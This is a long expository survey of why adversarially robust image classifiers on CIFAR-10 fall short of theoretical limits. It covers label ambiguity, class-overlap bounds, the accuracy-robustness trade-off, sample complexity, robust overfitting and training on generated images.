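The annotations come from CIFAR-10H, a dataset with many people's labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images have scores below 0.1, and about 2% have scores above 0.7. (Zhang and Evans also mention some 400 images with scores above 1.2, which is impossible if only about 200 exceed 0.7.)

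They then checked whether models misclassify ambiguous images. They trained five network architectures in the standard way and two with adversarial training, and examined the errors at regular intervals during training. As the models became more accurate, the average label uncertainty of the images they still misclassified rose. For the leading robust models on RobustBench, this average was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

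The new limit comes from the problem

minimise μ(E_ε) subject to μ(E) ≥ α and LU(E) ≥ γ,

where LU(E) is the average score of the images in E and γ is a chosen threshold. One minus the minimum is the intrinsic robustness of all classifiers with a clean error of at least α and an error region at least as ambiguous as γ. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary concentration limit. A higher threshold rules out some error regions, so it can only lower the limit.

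The search places balls one at a time for ℓ2, as Mahloujifar and colleagues did, and hypercubes for ℓ∞. It considers only shapes whose images reach the threshold γ on average, and Zhang and Evans set γ to 0.17. Only the test images have annotations, so they searched on half of those images and measured the result on the other half.

At 8/255 and a clean error of 8%, the estimated limit fell from about 90% to 82%. The best model at the time had a robust accuracy of 66% at about the same clean error, so the gap shrank from 24 points to 16. The effect was much smaller at a clean error of 5%. The following table gives the estimated limits for that case, averaged over five repetitions.

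| Norm and budget | Limit without labels (γ = 0) | Limit with γ = 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

The 1.4-point drop at 8/255 is not much larger than the constrained estimate's standard deviation of 1.0. The drop at 8% clean error may be larger because ambiguous images are rare and scattered, so a larger region has to include them from more places.

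### The choice of threshold

Zhang and Evans took the value 0.17 from the errors of existing models. The 82% limit therefore applies only to classifiers that err on images about as ambiguous as those existing models get wrong. It would not apply to a classifier whose few errors fell on clear images. This weakens the result as an explanation of the gap, because how training distributes errors is part of what needs explaining.

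Zhang and Evans can reply that they want a limit for classifiers that someone could learn. Their experiments partly support this reply, because more accurate models had more ambiguous errors. If the trend continues, future models will exceed the threshold, and a higher threshold would give an even lower limit.

However, the 82% limit may be too low. Zhang and Evans describe it as roughly the most robustness one can hope for at this clean error, but the search may have missed regions that would raise it. At 16/255 without the label constraint, the search gave a limit of 87.9%, although Prescott and colleagues had already shown with half-spaces that 92.7% is possible. Ambiguity therefore explains at most about 8 of the 24 points, and a better search might reduce that number.

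The constraint also applies only to a region's average score, so a region qualifies if 83% of its images score 0 and the other 17% score 1. Such a region consists mostly of clear images that no sensible classifier would get wrong, which was the original complaint about the concentration limit. This flaw makes the limit too high, while a poor search makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

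Another experiment by Zhang and Evans measures more directly how much ambiguous images reduce robust accuracy. They had an adversarially trained model, the state of the art in 2019, abstain on the 2% of test images with scores above 0.7. Its robust accuracy on the rest rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. These figures imply that the model had failed under attack on about 170 of the 200 ambiguous images and on about 4,050 test images in all. Images that were highly ambiguous before any attack therefore account for only about 4% of its failures.

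The method needs human annotations, which few datasets have. Zhang and Evans tried to replace them with confident learning, a technique that finds likely labelling errors from a model's predicted probabilities. Over 30% of the images it flagged had a label uncertainty of zero, so it was a poor substitute.

### Limits from overlapping classes

Zhang and Evans use a label constraint but still assume that every image has one true label. Other researchers have dropped this assumption and asked how much robustness is possible when images of different classes lie close together.

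Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, consider two equally common classes, such as cats and dogs. If a cat image and a dog image are within 2ε of each other, an attacker who can move each image by up to ε can turn both into the same image halfway between them. A classifier can give that image only one label, so it must misclassify either the cat or the dog.

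Suppose a dataset has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and 10 of the cats each conflict in this way with a different dog. Every classifier then fails on at least 10 of the 200 images, so its adversarial risk is at least 5%. The largest possible set of pairs that share no images gives the exact minimum adversarial risk.

For general distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one probability distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Moving an image of one class onto an image of the other costs 0 if the two are within 2ε and 1 if they are not. If C is the lowest possible average cost, then

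lowest possible adversarial risk = (1 − C)/2.

In the cat and dog example, C is 0.9 and the risk is 5%. If the classes coincide, C is 0 and no classifier can do better than a coin toss. Unlike the concentration limit, this bound applies to every classifier, including one that makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. An error here means a prediction that differs from the original label, as in benchmarks.

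For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the attacker's best strategy is to shift all the inputs of each class by a fixed amount toward the other class. If the true label in the earlier two-cluster example is instead the cluster that an input came from, the best classifier without an attack misclassifies about 2.3% of inputs, because the clusters overlap slightly. An attacker with a budget of one standard deviation can halve the distance between the clusters, which raises the lowest possible error to 15.9%.

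Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the bound for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared it with the results of robustly trained networks. The gap widened as the budget increased, and it grew most on CIFAR-10. Class overlap in these datasets therefore left much of the networks' failure unexplained.

With more than two classes, the lowest possible error under attack can't always be found by looking only at pairs of images. If an attacker can turn a cat, a dog and a deer into the same image, a classifier can be right about only one of the three. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, record such groups in a conflict hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two images. The hypergraph can be used to find the exact lowest error for any finite dataset, but this takes so much computation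 that they also developed faster methods that give a range for it.

*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise uses optimal transport to bound the Bayes error under attack. The Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve, and it may be above zero because the same input can have different labels. For attacks that can move an input only a limited distance, the paper derives explicit bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

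### Distances between classes

These bounds can explain the gap at 8/255 only if images of different classes lie within 16/255 of each other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances in standard image datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) and found that they exceed twice the usual perturbation budget. No two images in CIFAR-10 therefore conflict at 8/255, and the overlap bound for the dataset is zero.

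A classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest image in the dataset is perfectly robust on the images in that dataset. A perturbed cat image is at most ε from the original and more than ε from every image of another class, so the classifier still labels it a cat.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* objects that the calculations of Bhagoji and colleagues treat the images in the dataset as if no others existed, when they are only a sample. In high dimensions, even classes that overlap completely can look well separated in a sample. For example, if 25,000 "cats" and 25,000 "dogs" are drawn from the same standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, the classes are identical and no classifier can tell them apart. Yet a typical cat and dog are about 78 standard deviations apart in ℓ2, and even the closest pair are likely to be more than 70 apart.

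Classifiers label new photographs with high accuracy, so the classes cannot overlap as they can in Gaussian noise. But the distances between sampled photographs cannot rule out that a few percent of cat photographs lie within 16/255 of some possible photograph of a dog.

### When a robust classifier exists

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* addresses the question for the whole distribution instead of a sample. Its two theorems give a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for the existence of a classifier that is robust to ℓ2 perturbations.

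If a classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ at budget ε, then at least one class has at least a fraction 1 − δ of its images in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where n is the number of dimensions and C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because a robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside the region for its class, and shrinking a high-dimensional region by even a small distance removes nearly all of its volume. For example, a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions keeps only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume when its radius falls by 1%.

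The sufficient condition requires separation as well as small volume, because two classes might occupy the same small set. Suppose that each class k has a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its images, and that at most a share γ of its images lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. (This γ is unrelated to the label threshold.) Then some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ. If the sets do not overlap when each is expanded by ε, the classifier assigns class k to every point within ε of S_k. If they do overlap, removing the overlaps adds at most γ to the risk.

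An example on the unit sphere shows how the impossibility theorems can fail to apply to such data. One class lies within a distance of 0.1 from a fixed point P, with a density that rises without limit toward P, and the other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues depends on the highest density of a class, so it is useless here. A flat boundary around the first class is quite robust. Points in that class have distances from P spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so an attacker with a budget of 0.01 can push only the outermost tenth of them across the boundary. In high dimension, almost none of the other class is close enough to cross, so the adversarial risk is about 5%.

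The paper argues that photographs should satisfy the condition, because a small perturbation is unlikely to turn a picture of a dog into one of a cat, but it does not measure this for the distribution of photographs. Even if the condition holds, the sets S_k may be so complicated that no practical method can learn them.

### The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Robust models on CIFAR-10 have about six points lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary models. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which such a loss is unavoidable.

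In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Many weak features are each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With η = 0.1, the sign of a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than guessing, but the sign of the average of 1,000 of them is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can change the mean of every weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1, or the reverse. A classifier that uses only these features then goes from 99.9% accuracy to 0.1%. One that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95%, because the attacker cannot change that feature's sign. No classifier can combine both advantages. If the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, the robust accuracy under this attack is at most

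δ · p/(1 − p).

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The proof compares attacked inputs with rare clean ones. After the attack, a typical input of class +1 has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. Clean inputs with this combination come from the 5% of class −1 where the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy must label most of those inputs −1, so it also labels the attacked inputs −1, because they look the same.

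This argument depends on counting errors against the original label. A clean input with those features almost always belongs to class −1, because the 1,000 weak features together outweigh the strong one. If the true label of an attacked input is instead the most probable label for its features, the accurate classifier is right to change its answer. Under this rule, the most accurate classifier has no adversarial examples, and the trade-off disappears.

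The appropriate rule depends on what the features represent. If the weak features are faint patterns that people do not notice, people will still see the original class, so the original label is the right standard. If the features are visible parts of the object, the attack has changed the true class.

Bhagoji and colleagues found a similar trade-off for Gaussian classes, where the best classifier against one perturbation budget ε may not be the best against another. When the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, an ℓ∞ attacker can cancel the difference between the two class means in any coordinate where it is at most 2ε. The best robust classifier therefore ignores that coordinate, although it would help with clean inputs.

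Neither example proves that classifying photographs requires a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues argue that it does not, since a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are more than 2ε apart. This settles the question for the images in a dataset, but for all possible photographs the answer still depends on whether the classes overlap.

### People's answers on attacked images

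*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports a direct test of the claim that small perturbations leave the class of a photograph unchanged. It used the 2,629 test images that the record CIFAR-10 model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked images and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They worked in batches of 100 over several days, and afterwards labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, classified the attacked images as a fourth participant.

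Average human accuracy on all 10,000 attacked test images would be 90.46% if people correctly labelled the 7,371 that the model had classified correctly, but nobody checked this assumption. People saw only the other 2,629 images, and the 90.46% figure implies that they labelled about 64% of those correctly. GPT-4 scored 44%.

The attack caused only part of this loss. Human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on their clean versions. This means people labelled 85% or 89% of the clean versions correctly, depending on whether the 25% is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. They therefore disagreed with the dataset on about 300 to 400 of these images without any attack. The perturbations added about 560 to 660 errors per person, or around 6 percentage points over the whole test set.

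The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most participants chose the same wrong class, because the perturbation had, for example, made a cat look like a bird. The others no longer showed any clear object. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimated human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%.

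CIFAR-10 images have only 32 × 32 pixels, so a small perturbation that alters a few edges or patches of colour may change whether people see a horse or a dog. The study cites earlier work in which perturbations made for robust networks fooled people more easily than those made for ordinary ones. A robust network probably relies more on features that people can see, so an attack on it has to change those features.

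Three people from one research group are a very small sample. They knew the dataset well but had no special training for the task, and some of their mistakes may reflect the poor quality of the images. But the attack targeted the network, and one aimed at human vision might have reduced their accuracy further. The researchers link the 90% to the plateau in their scaling laws, but the match could be a coincidence.

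The benchmark counts a classifier as correct when it keeps the original label, even on invalid images. The nearest-image classifier would do this for every image in the dataset, so it would get a perfect score while contradicting people on the 727 invalid images. Invalid images therefore lower the highest possible score only for classifiers that agree with people about what a perturbed image shows.

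The same problem can affect training. In one example from the study, the weaker attack used in adversarial training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Training still used the label "horse", which was now doubtful.

### How much of the gap these effects explain

The record model has a clean error of 6.3% and a gap of about 19 points. Zhang and Evans give no estimate for that clean error, but the limit fell by 1.4 points at a clean error of 5% and by about 8 points at 8%. Linear interpolation suggests a drop of about 4 points at 6.3%. This estimate applies only if the model's errors are about as ambiguous as those of its predecessors.

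The 727 invalid images make up 7.3% of the test set, but some of them may not count toward the gap, which excludes the 632 images that the model gets wrong without an attack. Invalid images account for anywhere from about 1 point of the gap, if all 632 are invalid and only 95 others remain, to the full 7.3 points, if none of the 632 are. The figure is probably closer to 7.3, since the attack itself lowered people's accuracy by about 6 points.

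If images from different classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues found, class overlap contributes nothing for the images in the dataset. Its effect for all photographs is unknown, but overlap would appear partly as ambiguous clean images and partly as perturbed images that people assign to another class, so adding a separate amount for it would count some images twice.

Ambiguous labels and invalid images probably also overlap, because an image that people can barely recognise needs only a small push to become unrecognisable. The two effects would together explain about 11 of the 19 points if they were entirely separate, and about 7 if the larger included all of the smaller. Adding the full 8 points that Zhang and Evans measured at the higher clean error to all 7.3 points from invalid images would still leave almost 4 points unexplained. Both studies used the same 10,000 test images,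 so the CIFAR-10H scores of the 727 invalid ones could be used to measure how much of the invalid-image effect was already present before the attack.

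## Too few training examples

A shortage of training data may explain part of the gap that ambiguous and invalid images do not. A learner must find a robust classifier from a finite training set, such as CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. If sample complexity is much higher for adversarial risk than for clean error, a dataset can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one.

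Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). They had adversarially trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified nearly all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the test images correctly, so it was mainly the network's robustness that failed to generalize. On MNIST, a network trained the same way had a robust accuracy of about 90%, with little difference between training and test digits.

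### Two Gaussian classes

To show that robustness can require more data whatever the learning method, Schmidt and colleagues analysed a simple task with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each of the n coordinates. The learner does not know the vector θ, which has length √n, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

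A single training example is enough for a clean error of 1% as long as σ is at most a small constant times n^(1/4). The learner multiplies the example by its label, uses the result as the weight vector w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of the score w·x. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can push this score toward the wrong sign by ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights.

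Suppose there are 10,000 coordinates, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, σ is 6 and the budget is 0.5. With one training example, each weight is a signal of size 1 plus noise of size 6. For a new input of class +1, the score has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the clean accuracy is 99.7%. The noise in the weights does little harm because it is unrelated to the noise in the new input, so the products of the two largely cancel when summed over the 10,000 coordinates.

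An attacker chooses the sign of each change according to the sign of its weight, so the effects add up instead of cancelling. The absolute weights sum to about 48,500, so the attacker can lower the score by about 24,300, which makes it negative for practically every input.

Averaging m training examples divides the noise in each weight by √m and leaves the signal unchanged. This removes most of the attacker's ability to change the classifier's output, as the next table shows for this example.

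| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Most the attacker can take from a score of 10,000 | Standard deviation of the score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85 | 24,300 | 3,650 | about 0% |
| 5 | 2.29 | 11,400 | 1,720 | 20% |
| 10 | 1.72 | 8,600 | 1,290 | 86% |
| 20 | 1.35 | 6,800 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The difference between clean and robust learning grows with the dimension. If σ grows in proportion to n^(1/4), one example is still enough for clean accuracy, but the number needed to reduce the noise in each weight to a fixed level grows in proportion to σ², and therefore to √n. In the example, 50% robust accuracy takes about 7 training examples. With a million coordinates and a σ of 19, it takes about 70. Schmidt and colleagues prove that for budgets between roughly n^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, on the order of ε²√n examples are enough for an adversarial risk of 1%.

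They also prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer than order ε²√n / log n. For this theorem they draw θ itself at random from a standard Gaussian. After m examples, the learner has a best guess z for θ. As far as he can tell, new inputs of class +1 are scattered around z and those of class −1 around −z, with the same spread. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract z from every input of the first class and add it to every input of the second. Both classes are then scattered around zero, and the learner has no information with which to separate them. A few noisy examples justify only a guess close to zero, which is why the attack succeeds when data are scarce. The expected adversarial risk is at least

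½ · P[ √(m/(σ² + m)) · max |vᵢ| ≤ ε ],

where the vᵢ are n independent standard normal variables. With a million coordinates, a σ of 19 and a budget of 0.5, this comes to 48% for any algorithm that has seen three examples.

The attack in this proof uses one perturbation per class and depends only on the training data, so it works against every model trained on that data. Similarly, adversarial examples made for one neural network often work against another.

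Concentration does not cause this failure. A learner who knew θ could use it as the weight vector. In the 10,000-coordinate example, his scores would have a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 600, and the attacker could lower each score by at most 5,000. The lower bound does depend on what the learner knows about θ in advance. If he knew that most of its entries were zero, for example, he might need fewer examples.

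### Binary data and thresholds

In a second model from the same paper, a better choice of classifier removes the need for extra data. Every input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1. Each of the two classes has a template, one the negative of the other, and each entry of an input matches its class's template with probability ½ + τ.

With 10,000 entries and a τ of 0.1, 60% of the entries agree. A linear classifier that uses one training example as its weights gives a new input a mean score of 400 with a standard deviation of about 98, so it is almost never wrong. But an attacker with a budget of only 0.1 can lower the score by 1,000. Schmidt and colleagues prove that linear classifiers again need a number of examples that grows roughly with √n when the budget is comparable to τ, and that no linear classifier is robust at budgets above 3τ.

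A nonlinear classifier can first round each entry to the nearer of +1 and −1. An attack with a budget below 1 can't change the sign of any entry, so rounding restores the original input. One training example is then enough for robust accuracy too.

Digits in MNIST consist mostly of pixels that are nearly black or nearly white, so Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with fixed thresholds. The network then needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where colour values are spread over the whole range, thresholds made no significant difference.

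They also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three, reaching a given robust accuracy required many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy stopped rising well before robust accuracy did. Xiong and colleagues reach the same general conclusion from 77 papers on data and robustness, but note that most of the formal results concern simple synthetic distributions like the two above.

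### Learning without assumptions about the distribution

In another line of theory, the distribution may be anything, and the number of examples a learner needs depends on the class of classifiers it chooses from, such as all linear classifiers. The VC dimension d of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers in n dimensions whose boundary passes through the origin have a VC dimension of n. In ordinary learning, given a number of examples roughly proportional to d, the learner can pick any member of the class with the fewest training errors.

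The robust counterpart, called robust empirical risk minimisation, is to pick a member that an attacker can fool on the fewest training examples. Adversarial training approximates this rule. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that the rule can fail even for a class with a VC dimension of 1.

The construction starts with 3m inputs so far apart that an attacker cannot turn any two of them into the same point. Each classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere except at m isolated weak points, where it outputs −1. Each of a classifier's weak points is within the attacker's reach of a different input, and no two classifiers share a weak point. Suppose the true label is always +1 and the data come only from the 2m inputs near which one particular classifier in the class has no weak point. That classifier is then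 perfectly robust on this data.

A learner that sees m of those inputs can choose a classifier that is robust on all of them. But that classifier has m weak points near inputs the learner has not seen, and it cannot tell which of these inputs belong to the distribution. On average about half do, so the adversarial risk is about 25%. Montasser and colleagues then combine such classes for every m into one class, so no amount of data is enough.

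The failure affects every proper learner, which must return a classifier from the class. An improper learner may return something else, such as a majority vote of several classifiers. At any point, at most one classifier in the construction gives −1, so a majority vote among any three of them gives +1 everywhere and is perfectly robust. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class with finite VC dimension and every kind of perturbation, but their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with d.

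### Robust learning at the cost of ordinary learning

Two papers removed that exponential cost in 2026. In August, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved a bound linear in d for the case in which some member of the class has no adversarial risk. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently proved the same bound and extended it, without additional logarithmic factors, to the case in which no member is perfect. To reach an adversarial risk of at most r with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of examples of order

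(d + log(1/δ)) / r.

If no member of the class is perfect, r² replaces r, and the learner comes within r of the best adversarial risk in the class. Both rates match those of ordinary learning up to a constant factor. No learner can improve on them in general, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker cannot change anything.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, applies robust empirical risk minimisation to every subset of the training set, and the resulting classifiers vote on each new input. Taking every subset is equivalent to flipping a coin for each example to decide whether to keep it. To bound the risk when a perfect member exists, they remove one of the m training examples, run the method on the others and attack the removed example. Suppose this attack succeeds for q of the m examples.

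1. Success on an example means that, at some perturbed version of it, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong. Half of all subsets omit the example, so at least a quarter of all classifiers are wrong at that point.
2. The average classifier is therefore wrong at a quarter or more of the q perturbed points. It follows that at least one subset in 16 yields a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of them.
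3. A classifier cannot be wrong at a perturbed version of an example in its own subset, because it fits that subset robustly. If it is wrong at q/5 points, its subset must have omitted all the corresponding examples. For any particular set of q/5 examples, only a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets omit them all.
4. When q is larger than d, the VC dimension allows at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q points, where e is about 2.718. So 1/16 can be no larger than (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5), which is impossible once q exceeds 60d.

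The attack thus succeeds on at most 60d examples, however large m is, so the expected adversarial risk on a new input is at most about 60d/m. For a class with VC dimension d = 10 and m = 60,000 examples, this bound is 1%. Combining votes from training sets of different sizes turns the bound on expected risk into one that holds with high probability.

Voting works because classifiers trained on different subsets have different weak points, even though each classifier may have weak points near many inputs. In Montasser's analysis, any one perturbation of a typical input fools only a small share of the classifiers, although nearly every classifier may be fooled by some perturbation.

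Nobody could train a classifier on all 2^m subsets, but a random selection of them is enough. The number selected must be on the order of the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the class when inputs and classifiers swap roles. This can be as high as 2^(d+1) − 1, although for many natural classes it is close to d. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that calls the minimisation rule fewer times than the dual VC dimension can have an adversarial risk above 20% with probability at least one third, even with unlimited data. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three classifiers achieves the optimal rate. These results don't address whether the minimisation itself can run in reasonable time.

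### Data or learner

The 2026 theorems are consistent with the Gaussian model, in which robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning. The theorems compare the hardest distributions for each task, while Schmidt and colleagues compare the two tasks on one distribution. For linear classifiers in 10,000 dimensions, both tasks require on the order of 10,000 examples in the worst case. The Gaussian distribution is much easier, requiring one example for clean accuracy and about 20 for robust accuracy, so robust learning can need many more examples there without needing more in the worst case.

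If a network withstands attacks on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images, the theorems weaken the common inference that the training set is too small. The set may contain enough information, and the fault may lie in training a single network to minimise the robust training error. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would generalise better, but leave this to future work.

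But the theorems do not show that 50,000 photographs are enough. The networks used on CIFAR-10 can memorise even random labels for the training images, so their VC dimension is probably at least 50,000. That puts the bound of 60d/m far above 1, which makes it useless. Ordinary networks learn photographs well, so photographs presumably form a much easier distribution than the worst case. The relevant comparison is therefore the kind that Schmidt and colleagues made.

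### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust accuracy on test images throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it peaked shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the training steps), then fell while robust training loss kept improving. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tested. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, training until the network fits the training set perfectly rarely hurts test accuracy.

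| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

These figures come from projected gradient descent, a weaker test than AutoAttack, and the best values are slightly favourable because Rice and colleagues picked them using the test images. Even so, stopping early made ordinary adversarial training as robust as TRADES, a method that adds a penalty for any change in the prediction under attack. Many researchers had regarded TRADES as a substantial advance. Its published robust accuracy was 56.6%, but this also fell to about 49% when training continued to the end.

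Overfitting is a typical symptom of too little data, and several standard remedies helped little here. Changing the size of the network did not remove it. Weight penalties and several ways of altering the training images reduced it, but none did better than early stopping alone. Only a method that added unlabelled images did better, giving a more robust model at some points in training.

Early stopping recovers about 8 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the result is still far below the limit. A close fit to the training set also doesn't have to be harmful. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that infinitely many large networks have almost no adversarial training error and still generalise well, if the classes are well separated and the data quality and perturbation budget are suitable. They constructed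 these networks directly instead of training them, so the theorem leaves open whether training would find one.

### More photographs, with and without labels

If data are the bottleneck, more images should help, and they need not have labels. An attack succeeds only if the classifier was wrong to begin with or if the perturbation changes its prediction. So

adversarial risk ≤ clean error + share of inputs on which an attack can change the prediction.

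The method in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) is based on a decomposition of this kind. Only the first term depends on labels, and ordinary training already makes it small.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that unlabelled examples can close the gap in the Gaussian model. A classifier trained on the few labelled examples assigns labels to the unlabelled ones, and the learner then averages the newly labelled examples. In the 10,000-coordinate example, one labelled input gives a classifier that is right 99.7% of the time, so 20 inputs labelled by this classifier are almost as useful as 20 with true labels. If only half of the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant inputs, and therefore four times as many inputs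 in total.

For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. They labelled these with an ordinary classifier, then used TRADES to train a network on them together with the 50,000 original training images. Robust accuracy rose from 55.4% with TRADES on the original images alone to 62.5%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. A later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered the robust figure to 59.5%, the 2019 record on RobustBench. Training on the same 550,000 images without attacks gave 96.4% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, so additional data improve robustness only when used with a robust training method.

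On SVHN, the researchers added 531,000 images to a training set of 73,000 without using their labels, and gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Using the true labels added at most one more point. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), unlabelled images likewise gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

In a later comparison, extra photographs raised a stronger model's robust accuracy by 8.7 points. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best CIFAR-10 model at the time had a robust accuracy of 57.14% when trained on the original images and 65.87% when trained with the additional ones.

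More data may not restore the clean accuracy that robust models lose. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that enlarging the training set can raise a robust model's clean accuracy, lower it, or first do one and then the other. It also cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models.

### Images from generators

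Gowal and colleagues then tested whether the extra images had to be real. They trained a generative model and an ordinary classifier on only the 50,000 original images. The generative model produced new images, the classifier labelled them, and adversarial training used both sets. The best of the four generators they studied was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. With its images, robust accuracy reached 66.10%, about 9 points above the previous best without external data and slightly above the 65.87% reached with extra photographs.

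Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a newer diffusion model and raised the figure to 70.69%. On CIFAR-100, they raised robust accuracy by 8 points to 42.67%. They used no external data. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) confirms that their CIFAR-10 generator was trained only on the dataset's training images. About 70% of the images in each pass through the data were synthetic. The largest synthetic sets in this line of work contained 50 million images until *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* used 300 million in 2024.

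Such a generator cannot add information, because everything it produces depends on the 50,000 original images and on random numbers unrelated to photographs. In the Gaussian model, for example, a generator fitted to five examples would centre each class on their average, and the average of a million generated examples would be practically the same vector. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds for every procedure that starts from the given examples, including one that first trains a generator.

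The 50,000 images therefore contained enough information, given suitable assumptions about what images are like, for a robust accuracy of at least 70%. Earlier models, at 57%, did not make full use of it, so this part of the shortfall was due to the learner. The improvement must have come from better use of the data, including the assumptions built into the generator's design, and from other changes to the models and their training.

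Gowal and colleagues describe conditions under which the method can work. The ordinary classifier must label realistic images correctly, and the generator must almost never produce an image that is an adversarial example for that classifier. If the robust network has limited capacity, the generated images must also follow the true distribution closely. If the robust network has unlimited capacity, the generator needs only some chance of producing any given realistic image. The ordinary classifier then supplies correct labels for many new images, and adversarial training makes the predictions stable around them. With millions of different images, the network is also much less able to memorise individual ones.

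Under these conditions, even crude images can improve robustness. The researchers fitted a Gaussian distribution to the 5,000 training images of each class and drew a million extremely blurry images from the ten distributions. Training on batches of 80% real and 20% blurry images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. The benefit disappeared when more than half of each batch was blurry.

Generators can also help without supplying images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained classifiers to match the internal representations of a diffusion model and found consistent gains across several datasets, on top of the gains from synthetic images.

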